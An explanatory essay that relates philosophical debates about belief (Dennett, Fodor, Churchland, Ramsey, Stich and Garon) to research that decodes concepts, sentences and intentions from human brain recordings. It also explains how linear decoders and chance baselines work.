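# Reading beliefs off neural network activations: lessons from decoding human brains

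## What it would mean to find a belief inside a head or a network

For about twenty-five years, neuroscientists have trained computer programs to identify from recordings of brain activity what a person sees, means, intends or believes. Artificial intelligence researchers now train similar programs, called decoders, on the internal activity of language models, the networks behind chatbots. A decoder takes recorded activity and returns a label, such as the intention a person has formed. If it returns the right labels, it has detected something in the activity, but it is harder to say whether that something is a belief or an intention, partly because philosophers have long disagreed about what a belief is.

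In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that belief is objective, but that it does not follow that we should look for it inside the head. He set out the natural view with an example. Either you believe there is milk in the fridge or you do not (in which case you may have no opinion). If you do, that seems to be an objective fact about you, and it seems that your brain must be in some particular physical state that makes it true. A good enough science of the brain could then find out whether you believe there is milk in the fridge, even if you kept silent or lied.

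### Attitude and content

The belief about the milk consists of a content, that there is milk in the fridge, and an attitude, believing. Someone can take a different attitude to the same content, such as hoping or fearing that there is milk in the fridge, or take the same attitude to a different content. Philosophers call all such states propositional attitudes. They have content because they are about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything.

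*Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland, 1981) compares "believes that p" to "has a mass of n kilograms". The second phrase describes a definite physical property once n is replaced with a number, and the first describes a definite psychological property once p is replaced with a proposition. Everyday psychology uses logical relations between propositions in the way that laws of physics use arithmetical relations between numbers. One of Churchland's sample laws is that someone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, will also believe that q, barring confusion or distraction.

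Brain activity that correlates with milk is at best evidence that a person's mental state is about milk. A person can want milk, picture it, read the word or remember that it ran out yesterday without believing there is any in the fridge. To find that belief, an investigator has to identify activity that distinguishes believing from other attitudes to the same content, and that content from other content.

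### What Fodor, Churchland and Dennett expected to find

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Churchland treats it as a theory, and the main philosophical positions about the mind as predictions of how that theory will fare once neuroscience is complete. On this reading, the positions have implications for what a search inside the head should find.

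Intentional realism is the view that beliefs and desires are real inner states that have content and cause behaviour. Jerry Fodor gave it its most definite form, the language of thought. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan, 1995) gives an example: to believe that Clinton is a Democrat is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence that means that Clinton is a Democrat. The sentence supplies the content, and the relation makes the state a belief rather than, say, a desire. In the crudest version, the brain keeps believed sentences in one store and desired sentences in another. If this view is right, a search should find, for each active belief, a state whose parts correspond roughly to the words of a sentence. The part that stands for milk in a belief about milk should also appear in a desire for milk. The inner sentences need not look alike in different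 brains, because Fodor was also a functionalist, who defined mental states by their causes and effects and left open what they consist of. A decoder that works on one brain and fails on the next therefore does not refute his view.

The main reason to expect such a code is that people can think indefinitely many thoughts with a finite brain. Something must combine a limited stock of elements into new thoughts, and human language is the only system known to do that on the required scale. Dennett sums up the argument as "what else could it be?" and thinks it a good reason to pursue the hypothesis. It is a weaker reason to believe the hypothesis, since there may be alternatives that no one has thought of.

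Churchland holds the opposite view, eliminativism, which says that folk psychology is a false theory and that beliefs and desires as it describes them do not exist. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, the workings of memory or how infants learn before they have language, that it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and that its categories connect with nothing in biology or neuroscience. On this view, the true account of cognition would differ from folk psychology about as much as modern chemistry differs from alchemy, and a complete search would find plenty of activity that controls behaviour but no states that match beliefs.

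Churchland also rejects the functionalist defence that beliefs are abstract. He argues that an alchemist could have kept a bad theory alive the same way, by redefining being "ensouled by mercury" as the disposition to shine, to melt under heat and so on. The point is fair, but the record he cites against folk psychology is less damaging than it looks, because several items on it are gaps rather than errors. A theory can leave sleep unexplained and still be right that people open the fridge because they believe there is milk in it, and Churchland concedes that folk psychology predicts ordinary behaviour remarkably well. In 1981 he claimed only that elimination is a possibility to take very seriously.

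Dennett starts from that predictive success. We predict what someone will do by treating them as a rational agent, working out what such an agent ought to believe and want in their situation, and inferring what it would then do. Dennett calls this the intentional strategy. His interpretationism says that to have beliefs is to behave in a way that such attributions reliably predict, whatever the inner mechanism. The attributions must also add predictive power. We could "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is because it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but this adds nothing to what we already knew about lecterns, whereas attributing beliefs to people tells us a great deal about what they will do. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth, and who foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker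 orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

Dennett separates two claims. The first is that describing people by their beliefs captures a real pattern in what they do, which he regards as beyond doubt. The second is that a pattern of roughly the same shape inside the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. He expected some version of the second claim to prove correct, if "version" is read loosely, but it is a further empirical claim, and people would still have beliefs if it were false. On his view, an inner state counts as a representation because of the part it plays in regulating the behaviour of a system that already qualifies as a believer. Where behaviour supports two attributions equally well, as it may with people who deceive themselves,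 there may be no fact about which is correct for a scanner to discover.

### What reading a belief in the brain would take

Dennett had tested that last idea on a harder case than milk. *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1981) describes Sam, a reputable art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are poor and help out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him so that he thinks they are good. He would deny the first until he died, so nothing he does will show which is true, yet most people feel that one of them is. A scientist could look in his brain instead, match brain states to beliefs that Sam admits to, learn the code, and read off the belief he hides. People who train decoders do something very similar.

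Dennett suspected that the idea of brain writing was incoherent, though he found it tempting. He could not prove it, so he listed what a genuine system of brain writing would need. It would need a grammar, so that someone who had learned part of the code could work out the rest. Its sentences would have to differ physically, in ways an instrument could detect. For the most part, they would have to fit what the person evidently believes and be consistent with one another. The brain would also need a mechanism to read the sentences, connecting them to action.

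Research on locusts illustrates that last requirement. Physiologists found a code in the locust's nervous system that carries accurate information about the position of the wings. When experimenters replaced the signal with random input, the insect flew as well as before. A decoder could have read wing position accurately from those nerves, even though the locust apparently makes no use of the information.

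The demand for consistency also applies to inserting a belief into a brain. Suppose someone rewires Tom's brain to insert the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. A friend in a bar asks whether he has any brothers or sisters, and Tom says yes, an older brother in Cleveland. When the friend asks the brother's name, Tom either catches himself and takes it back, or insists that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett argues that in both cases Tom has acquired a tendency to produce a sentence, not a belief. To insert the belief, the scientist would also have to insert many others that cohere with it, perhaps indefinitely many. Dennett mentions a colleague's suggestion that the scientist might not have to, because Tom might unconsciously invent the supporting beliefs himself, as an oyster coats a grain of sand.

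A brain also has no room to store every belief as a separate sentence. You believe that salt is not green, that it is not sugar, that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant, and so on without end. The brain must store a core set of beliefs and derive the rest when needed. But the mechanism that derives them also needs information about what follows from what and which stored items are relevant. If that information were also stored as sentences, something would have to look them up and draw consequences from them, which would require still more information. At some point the brain must hold information in a form other than sentences. Searching for stored beliefs one by one would therefore miss most of what a person believes.

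The essay ends by questioning the intuition about Sam. Dennett thought the hypothesis more workable for judgments, the particular thoughts that occur to someone one at a time, than for beliefs. But even if the scientist found that Sam's last thought was that he had fathered a great artist, that thought might have been more self-deception. If this finding would not settle the question, Dennett asks, why are we so sure that Sam had one belief and not the other? A realist can answer that a belief might be detectable in the brain even if it never appears in a deathbed thought. Dennett's argument does not rule this out, but it shows that matching brain states to avowed beliefs is not enough to identify such a belief.

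### The network that stored sixteen sentences

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) turned Churchland's very general forecast into a specific argument, using an artificial network small enough to draw on one page.

Ramsey and colleagues began by asking when a new theory shows that the things in an old one do not exist. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that there were no planets. Lavoisier's chemistry, however, contained nothing that phlogiston could be, so phlogiston was rejected altogether. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates such cases. One has to judge whether the new theory contains anything that the old entity could plausibly turn out to be. To make that judgment about beliefs, they needed to say what a belief would have to be like.

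Their answer is propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, have interpretable content and individually play a causal role. They argue that common sense includes all three parts:

- Beliefs are discrete in that people can gain or lose them singly. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
- Their content figures in generalisations. People who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby, and "believes that there is a dog nearby" picks out a class of people about whom one can make further predictions, however much they differ in other ways.
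- A particular belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on the belief about the hotel, on the one about the train, or on both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which.

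Older computer models of memory fit this picture easily. In a semantic network, for example, each remembered proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. Deleting a node removes that one memory, and you can see which memories took part in answering a question by checking which nodes became active.

Ramsey and colleagues instead built a network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. In such a network, each hidden or output unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection it arrives on. The unit then adds up the results along with a constant, called its bias, and converts the total into the number it passes on, called its activation. Each sentence was encoded as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The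 training set contained ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills" and "Fish have fleas". Training used backpropagation, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the weights and biases to reduce the error at the output. It stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answer for two sentences outside the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

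No part of this network stands for "Dogs have fur" and nothing else. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases. Every sentence passes through the same four hidden units, and any given weight helps determine the answer to many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues therefore argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the information that dogs have fur was active or idle when the network processed a sentence about cats, though we could ask the same about one of Clouseau's beliefs.

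They then trained a second network on the same list plus one more sentence, "Fish have eggs". The weights of Network B differed from those of Network A in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new sentence. One could train indefinitely many further networks on slightly longer or shorter lists, and all of them would store the information that dogs have fur. But their units and weights would have nothing in common that a scientist could use to group them. These networks would not form a natural class in the theory of networks, although people who believe that dogs have fur form one in folk psychology.

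Ramsey and colleagues conclude that there are no beliefs if human memory works this way and if such networks describe psychology itself, rather than the hardware on which some sentence-like system runs. They do not argue that memory does work this way, and they say that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd may take it as a reason to reject the networks as models of memory.

Two of the objections they discuss bear directly on decoding. The first is that a belief is a pattern of activation. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence produced its own list of four numbers. They reply that a pattern of activation lasts only while the input is there, whereas you have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and were not thinking about it until just now. The second objection is that the lasting belief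 is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. They reply that the same weights underlie all the network's dispositions, and nothing makes one of them active while another is idle. These replies are reasonable for long-standing beliefs, but a pattern of activation could still be a belief in use, which is the most that a decoder trained on activations could be expected to find.

The other objection is that the network might store its sentences separately after all, in a code too well hidden for anyone to notice. A word processor, for example, scatters the parts of a sentence across its memory. Someone inspecting the memory would struggle to find the sentence, but someone who knew the system could erase it and leave the rest intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such a code and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but they say the critic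 has to give some reason to expect it. That was a fair reply in 1990. Their concession also makes part of their case a question for experiment, since decoders are tools for finding order that nobody can see by looking at the weights.

The main reply in the literature does not depend on such a discovery. Egan restates the argument as follows. The network has no discrete part that represents a particular proposition, so the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. Folk psychology says that particular beliefs do play causal roles, so if the best models of the mind are networks like this, folk psychology is false. The first inference holds only if a representation must be a discrete part in order to be a cause, and Ramsey and colleagues never argue for that. A representation spread over many units can still have effects. Egan compares it to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which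 geneticists treat as a single item with a distinct effect. The complex of chemical structures that realises the gene may not be a natural unit for biochemists, but nobody infers that the gene does nothing. She also cites a very simple network, from work by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though the network stores it in a distributed way.

Egan is right that the inference fails. She shows that a distributed state can be a distinct cause, but not whether any given network contains one. Forster and Saidel's example suggests a way to test this by changing the pattern that supposedly carries one belief and seeing whether only the behaviour that depends on that belief changes. Tom's brother in Cleveland complicates the test, because a real change of belief ought to change some others too. Ramsey and colleagues allow for this, saying that a single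 belief may presuppose a network of related ones. Ideally, then, the intervention would produce the changes that follow from the belief's content and no others.

### How a linear decoder works

Most of the experiments on brains and networks begin with something simpler than intervention. An investigator measures activity at n places and writes the measurements as a list of numbers, a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A linear decoder has a weight for each place, which together form a second vector w, and a constant b. It computes the score

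w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and returns one label if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. Take two places, with w = (2, −1) and b = −4. Activity of (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, so the decoder returns "yes". Activity of (1, 2) gives 2 − 2 − 4 = −4, and it returns "no".

If each recording is plotted as a point, the points with a score of zero form a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more measurements, that divides the space in two. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary. When the recordings come from a language model and the labels are "true" and "false", researchers call the direction of w a truth direction. Network A's output unit computed the same kind of sum from the four hidden activations, so a linear decoder of those activations could have separated the true sentences on the list from the false ones without error. Ramsey and colleagues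 could have accepted this without weakening their argument, because a boundary between true and false inputs is not a separate state for each belief.

To train a decoder, the investigator collects labeled recordings and has an algorithm choose the w and b whose scores best match the labels. A good match on those same recordings proves very little. When each recording contains at least as many measurements as there are recordings, which is common with brain scans, some choice of w and b will almost always fit any labels, even ones assigned by tossing a coin. The investigator therefore trains the decoder on only some of the recordings and counts how often it is right on the rest.

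That count needs to be compared with chance. When two labels are equally common, guessing by coin flip is right half the time on average. A decoder that gets 12 of 20 held-out recordings right has an accuracy of 60%, but coin flips would do at least as well about one time in four. If it gets 60 of 100 right, the accuracy is the same, but coin flips would do at least as well only about three times in a hundred. When one label is more common, the accuracy to beat is higher. Ten of the sixteen sentences in Network A's list were true, so a decoder that always returned "true" would score 62.5% without having learned anything about the sentences.

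It also matters what the investigator holds out of training, as an example in Dennett's essay on brain writing shows. A row of nine light bulbs has 512 on-off patterns, enough to signal the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, the number is a weighted sum of the bulbs, with weights 256, 128, 64 and so on down to 1. A linear decoder that returns the score itself as its answer can learn those weights from ten well-chosen examples and will then be right about the other 502 patterns. If someone has paired patterns and numbers at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but learning some pairs doesn't help a decoder predict the rest. It could memorise the pairs in its training set and recognise them in fresh recordings, but it would be at chance on any new pair. A decoder that succeeds on new recordings of old contents could therefore be reading a code that is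 only a list, whereas success with new contents suggests that the code is systematic, as Fodor's position requires. Dennett thought it an open question whether the brain needs a systematic code.

### What the numbers in x measure

In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), each number measures a change in blood oxygen in one voxel, a block of brain tissue typically two or three millimetres on a side. The change lags several seconds behind the activity of the hundreds of thousands of neurons in the block.

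Single-neuron recordings use fine electrodes to detect the electrical pulses of individual cells with millisecond precision. Each recorded value is usually the number of pulses in a short stretch of time. Surgeons place such electrodes in people almost only for medical reasons, and the electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons.

In an artificial network, an activation is the exact value a unit outputs for a given input. Researchers who have the network on their own computers can record all the activations, reproduce them up to rounding by running the same input again, and replace any of them while the network runs.

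## Decoding concepts and sentences from human brains

### Which kind of thing a person sees

In the 1990s, researchers using brain imaging found areas on the underside of the brain that respond most strongly to faces or to places. *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) tested whether weaker responses in the same tissue also carry information. Six people in an fMRI scanner looked at eight kinds of picture: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless patterns. The researchers divided each person's recordings into two halves. A comparison counted as correct if, for example, the pattern for chairs in one half correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the other half than with the pattern for shoes. The method got 96% of comparisons right, compared with 50% for guessing.

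For each pair of categories, Haxby and colleagues then discarded every voxel that responded most strongly to either one, and accuracy fell only to 94%. Even within the small area that responds most to faces, the category could be identified from the pattern 83% of the time. No patch of tissue responds only to chairs or only to shoes. Their patterns overlap, much as every sentence in Ramsey and colleagues' Network A used the same four hidden units, but they can still be told apart.

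This method can recognise only categories for which it already has a recorded pattern. It would work just as well if the brain's code were an arbitrary list with one pattern per category.

### Predicting the scan for a new noun

Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, built a model that can handle words for which it has no recordings. It works in the opposite direction from a decoder, starting with a word and predicting the brain activity that the word should produce. Researchers call this an encoding model. It describes each noun by 25 numbers, which measure how often the noun occurs together with each of 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "ride", in a trillion-word collection of text. The predicted activity of voxel v for word w is

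y_v(w) = c_v1 f_1(w) + c_v2 f_2(w) + … + c_v25 f_25(w)

where f_i(w) is the noun's number for verb i, and c_vi is a weight that regression estimates from the scans. "Celery" scores 0.84 for "eat", so its predicted scan consists largely of the pattern that goes with "eat".

Nine participants saw 60 concrete nouns, each with a picture, six times. The researchers trained the model on 58 nouns, used it to predict the scans for the other two, and checked whether the predictions matched the right scans. Accuracy averaged 77%, ranging from 68% to 85% across participants, where chance was 50%. The researchers then also removed from training every noun in the test words' categories, so that the model had to predict the scan for "celery" without having seen a scan for any vegetable. Accuracy still averaged 70%. The model could not do this if the patterns were an arbitrary list, so the code seems to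 be at least partly systematic.

This decoding is coarse, though. When both test words came from one category, such as celery and corn, accuracy was 62%. When the model ranked 1,001 candidate nouns, it placed the right one above about 72% of them on average, or roughly 280th. Participants also saw a picture with every word, so some of the activity the model predicts may reflect how things look rather than what the words mean.

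### Neurons that respond to one person

Recordings from single neurons give much sharper results for a few concepts. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find where their seizures began. Each patient first looked at about 90 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed several different pictures of each individual or thing that had set off a response. They recorded 993 units, each of which was one neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded mainly to different pictures of the same individual or thing.

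One neuron fired in response to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and her written name. It did not fire for other women dressed as Catwoman. Eight of the 132 responsive units reacted to both a person or thing and its written name. Letters on a screen look nothing like a face, so it is hard to describe what the inputs to one of these units share, except their subject. Quian Quiroga later called such cells "concept cells", according to Nautilus, a science magazine.

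A decoder for such a cell needs only a threshold on the number of pulses. The researchers measured performance across all possible thresholds with a single score, the probability that a random picture of the right person sets off more pulses than a random other picture. Chance is 0.5. The median for the 51 units was 0.94, and a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston scored 1.00. But these are the best cells out of 993, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues do not think each one stands for a single person. Some responded to two people, and the researchers found a picture that worked for each cell after trying only a few, which suggests that each would also respond to pictures of others that they did not try.

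In one recording that comes close to the subject of belief, a unit responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to pictures of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. Its activity seems to have depended on what the patient thought the building was. But the two buildings presumably look alike to someone who confuses them, so resemblance may explain part of the response to the temple. The unit also responded to the written words, when there was no building to identify, which suggests that it signalled the topic rather than a judgment.

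### Reconstructing the gist of a story

The content of a belief is a whole proposition, which a decoder that only picks out single concepts, such as celery or Halle Berry, cannot recover. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and two colleagues published a decoder that produces continuous text. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers trained a separate decoder for each. The decoders then produced text from scans of the same people listening to new stories.

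The decoder got some words right and more often captured the gist. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder returned "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The decoder performed much better than chance on several measures. Participants also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's output. When participants watched silent films, the decoders produced rough descriptions of the events.

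A decoder trained on one person failed on another. Decoders also failed when participants named animals in their heads or told themselves a different story while the recording played. They therefore seem to depend on what a person is attending to, not just on the sound reaching their ears.

### How a language model helps to write the answer

fMRI is too slow to follow speech word by word. In a typical set-up, the scanner takes an image every two seconds, during which a person hears between three and ten words, and the blood response to each word overlaps with the response to its neighbours. Many word sequences would fit the same scans about equally well. A language model helps to choose between them, because it has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which.

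Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, describe the procedure, which extends that of Mitchell and colleagues from nouns to stories:

1. The participant listens to many hours of stories. A language model turns the words into vectors of numbers, and linear regression learns to predict each voxel's activity from those vectors.
2. To decode a new scan, the system keeps a short list of candidate texts. A language model proposes several likely continuations of each.
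3. The encoding model predicts the brain activity that each continuation would produce, and the system calculates how probable the recorded activity is, given that prediction.
4. The system keeps the continuations that fit best and repeats the process until the scan ends.

The aim is to find the word sequence S that is most probable given the brain response R. By Bayes' rule,

P(S | R) ∝ P(R | S) × P(S)

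The first factor on the right measures how well the text fits the scan, and the second measures how probable the text is without the scan. Suppose the language model rates "I drove home" nine times as probable as "I drove hens", but "I drove hens" fits the scan three times as well. The product then favours "I drove home" by three to one, even if the story was actually about hens. In practice, the second factor is applied through the language model's proposals in step 2, so the decoder cannot choose a continuation that the model never proposes, however well it would have fitted the scan.

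Fluent output is therefore no evidence that the brain data contributed anything. The test is to run the system without the right brain data and see how much worse it does. Antonello and colleagues defined chance as the score of text that the language model writes with no brain data. Their three participants had each heard about 20 hours of stories. An older version of the decoder averaged 16 standard deviations above chance in similarity of meaning, and an improved version averaged 23.

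The decoded text reads worse than those figures suggest. In the test story, the narrator has no shoes and no wallet but is all right because she has her cigarettes. From one participant's scans, the improved decoder produced text about someone who has no savings but is not homeless and can afford groceries. From another's, it produced text about someone exhausted who could have used a cup of coffee. The first keeps the idea of lacking some things but managing anyway. A reader with only the second would have little idea what the story was about.

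Antonello and colleagues also ran a test in which the language model generated no text. They checked whether the words a participant had actually heard fit the scan better than over 140,000 other stretches of text. For the participant with the best scores, the true words ranked first at more than 30% of about 900 time points. Guessing would almost never achieve this, so the scans contain a good deal of information about the story, even where the decoder produces the wrong sentences.

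*BrainLLM* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model a more direct role by converting a scan into vectors and inserting them into the model's prompt, after the preceding text of the story. On data from eight people listening to stories, a measure of overlap with the true words was 0.190 with the right scans and 0.167, nearly nine tenths as high, with scans from the wrong moments. Human judges preferred the output from the right scans in 48% of cases and from the wrong ones in 39%. The scans helped most where the story took a turn that the language model had not predicted.

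Some decoders score about as well without brain data. Suvakovic and Grant-Richards (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, built a system that picked the right text out of 100 options 43% of the time, where chance was 1%. When they replaced the scans with zeros, it did almost as well. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) reports that models using EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, scored similarly when given random numbers instead. The usual evaluation also gave the models the correct previous word at every step, which at least tripled their scores. Without that help, they often began with "He was…", regardless of what the person had been reading. Several systems still depend on this kind of help, according to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026).

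### Plausible pictures from scrambled scans

Decoders that produce pictures have the same weakness, with an image generator in place of the language model. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two well-known systems, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and the other by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both use regression to turn a scan into features of an image and its caption, then pass these features to a generator that can draw almost anything.

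Shirakawa and colleagues first tested the systems on the original studies' dataset, and the pictures again resembled what participants had seen. They then tried a second dataset, whose test images came from different categories than its training images. There the systems produced realistic pictures of the wrong things, even when participants had looked at simple geometric shapes. An older method without a text-guided generator gave faithful results on both datasets, so the scans did not cause the failure.

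Next they shuffled each voxel's values across the test images, so that the input had nothing to do with what the person had seen. Takagi and Nishimoto's procedure, which generated five pictures for each scan and kept the one most like the original, still produced convincing matches from the scrambled scans. Ozcelik and VanRullen had not selected their pictures in this way. The original dataset contained only about 40 kinds of scene, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and its test images closely resembled its training images, so a handful of guesses would often include a good match.

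The mathematics of regression makes this worse. When a linear model predicts many features from the same voxels, its prediction is always a weighted sum of the feature vectors in its training set:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The scan determines only the weights m. If the training images cover 40 kinds of scene, the decoder can return only mixtures of those 40. Shirakawa and colleagues removed one kind at a time from training, such as skiing, and tested whether the decoder could place images of that kind correctly. For many kinds, it placed none correctly. They conclude that the pictures were mostly a blend of classification into categories from the training images and content made up by the generator.

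The same decoders often beat chance when they only had to say which of two images a person had seen, the sort of test that Haxby and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues used. Shirakawa and colleagues explain how such a score can mislead. If a test set contains k equally common categories, and a decoder tells categories apart with accuracy q but only guesses within them, its expected score is

0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q

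The noun experiment used 12 categories, so a decoder that separated the categories perfectly but guessed between nouns in the same category, such as celery and corn, would score about 96%. Mitchell and colleagues' figure of 62% within categories is therefore better evidence about particular nouns than their headline figure.

Shirakawa and colleagues leave open the possibility that decoders can read new contents. In their simulations, a linear decoder identified kinds of item that were missing from its training set, provided the training examples varied in enough different ways. Adding more examples of the same few kinds did not help.

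### How the builders of decoders have responded

Some researchers avoid generating text. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) predicts only vectors for the meaning of speech, because scores for generated text would depend heavily on the model that wrote it. Other researchers generate text and measure how much the language model contributes. The system in *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) decodes a few keywords from EEG, and a language model builds a sentence around them with help from a task-specific collection of sentences. The system's score with decoded keywords was much closer to its score with perfect keywords than to its score with random ones.

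*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) reports the most careful attempt so far to limit the language model's role in decoding. Six people watched short videos in an fMRI scanner. A linear decoder learned to predict, from each scan, the features that a language model computes from captions of the video. To describe a new video, the system starts from a meaningless placeholder. A second language model suggests words to insert or replace, and the system keeps the versions whose features best match those decoded from the brain. After 100 rounds, the result is usually a sentence. The descriptions identified the right video among 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance.

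Horikawa tested whether the word order came from the brain or from the language model. Word order matters for beliefs because "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird" use the same concepts to say different things. Shuffling the words of a finished description made it match the decoded features less well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since the system had already selected the description for its match. In a more persuasive test, Horikawa trained the decoder on captions with scrambled word order. The same language model then produced incoherent strings of relevant words, so it does not impose sentence structure on whatever it receives.

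But the videos came from the web and mostly showed ordinary events. Horikawa acknowledges that the system may rely on what usually happens, and that nobody has yet tried it on unusual scenes, such as a man biting a dog. He describes the system as an "interpretive interface", not a literal reconstruction of what is in the mind.

Decoders can now also decode content without a stimulus during the scan. Horikawa's participants recalled videos, and for the best participants the decoder identified the correct video out of 100 nearly 40% of the time. *MindAlign* (2026) reports decoding Japanese sentences from five people's inner speech, with better scores than random and image-only baselines. Guo, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference*, decoded stories in five languages and beat a random-output control in all four of their datasets. They also report some success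 in predicting ratings of people's self-generated thoughts.

### Content without the attitude

The decoders of nouns, stories and videos learned from labels for content, such as a word, a passage or a caption. The labels did not record whether the participant believed, doubted or merely imagined that content, so the decoders cannot distinguish these cases. For example, the participant whose scan produced the sentence about learning to drive may well have had a licence, since they were following a stranger's story.

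Horikawa's result with recalled videos shows the limitation more clearly. He trained the decoder only on people who were watching videos, and it works on people who are remembering them because it relies on activity common to both states. People who see a bird eating a snake normally believe that there is a bird in front of them, but not when they recall the clip with their eyes closed. The decoder is meant to produce the same sentence in both cases.

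The attitude may still leave a trace in the scan, and some studies of intention and belief have looked for one.

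## Decoding intentions and beliefs from human brains

Intentions are easier to study in a scanner than beliefs because people can form an intention on the spot and then act on it. The experimenter can tell from the action what the person intended.

### Choosing to add or subtract

In *Reading hidden intentions in the human brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) scanned people with fMRI while they freely chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* (Funahashi, 2017) describes the procedure. When the word "select" appeared, the participant silently chose one of the two tasks. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, the two numbers appeared, followed by a screen with four possible answers: the sum, the difference and two wrong numbers. The participant's answer revealed which task they had chosen.

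The answers appeared in random positions, so participants could not prepare a particular button press during the delay, and a decoder that worked on scans from the delay could not simply be detecting that preparation. *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?* (Lages and Jaworska, 2012) reports that accuracy averaged 71% in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and 61% in an area further to the left, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment had only eight participants.

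Like the decoders of nouns and stories, this one learned to distinguish contents (adding and subtracting), not attitudes. Someone who has decided to add and has to wait ten seconds may well repeat "add" in their head, and the decoder might be detecting that word. To rule this out, an experimenter would need trials in which people kept "add" in mind for some other reason, such as remembering another player's choice.

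Before their experiment, Haynes and colleagues knew that activity in the prefrontal cortex could reflect preparation for a movement, a set of options held in mind, the general work of setting up a new task, or a memory of earlier responses. The random answer positions deal with the possibility of movement preparation. The possibility that the activity reflects a memory of earlier responses became the main objection to this line of research.

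### Button presses predicted seconds in advance

In 2008, Soon and colleagues, including Haynes, published a similar experiment with an even simpler choice. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. They pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. A decoder predicted the button with 60% accuracy from activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. Lages and Jaworska put the earliest predictive activity at up to 10 to 12 seconds before the reported decision. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), Bode, He and colleagues repeated the task with a more powerful scanner. Their accuracy reached 57%, and they could first decode the choice about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision.

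A choice between two equally likely buttons contains one bit of information, and a decoder that is right 60% of the time supplies only about 0.03 bits. Either the brain had already made the choice and the scanner measured it very poorly, or the early activity only made one button more likely. These results therefore don't establish that the brain forms an intention long before the person knows of it.

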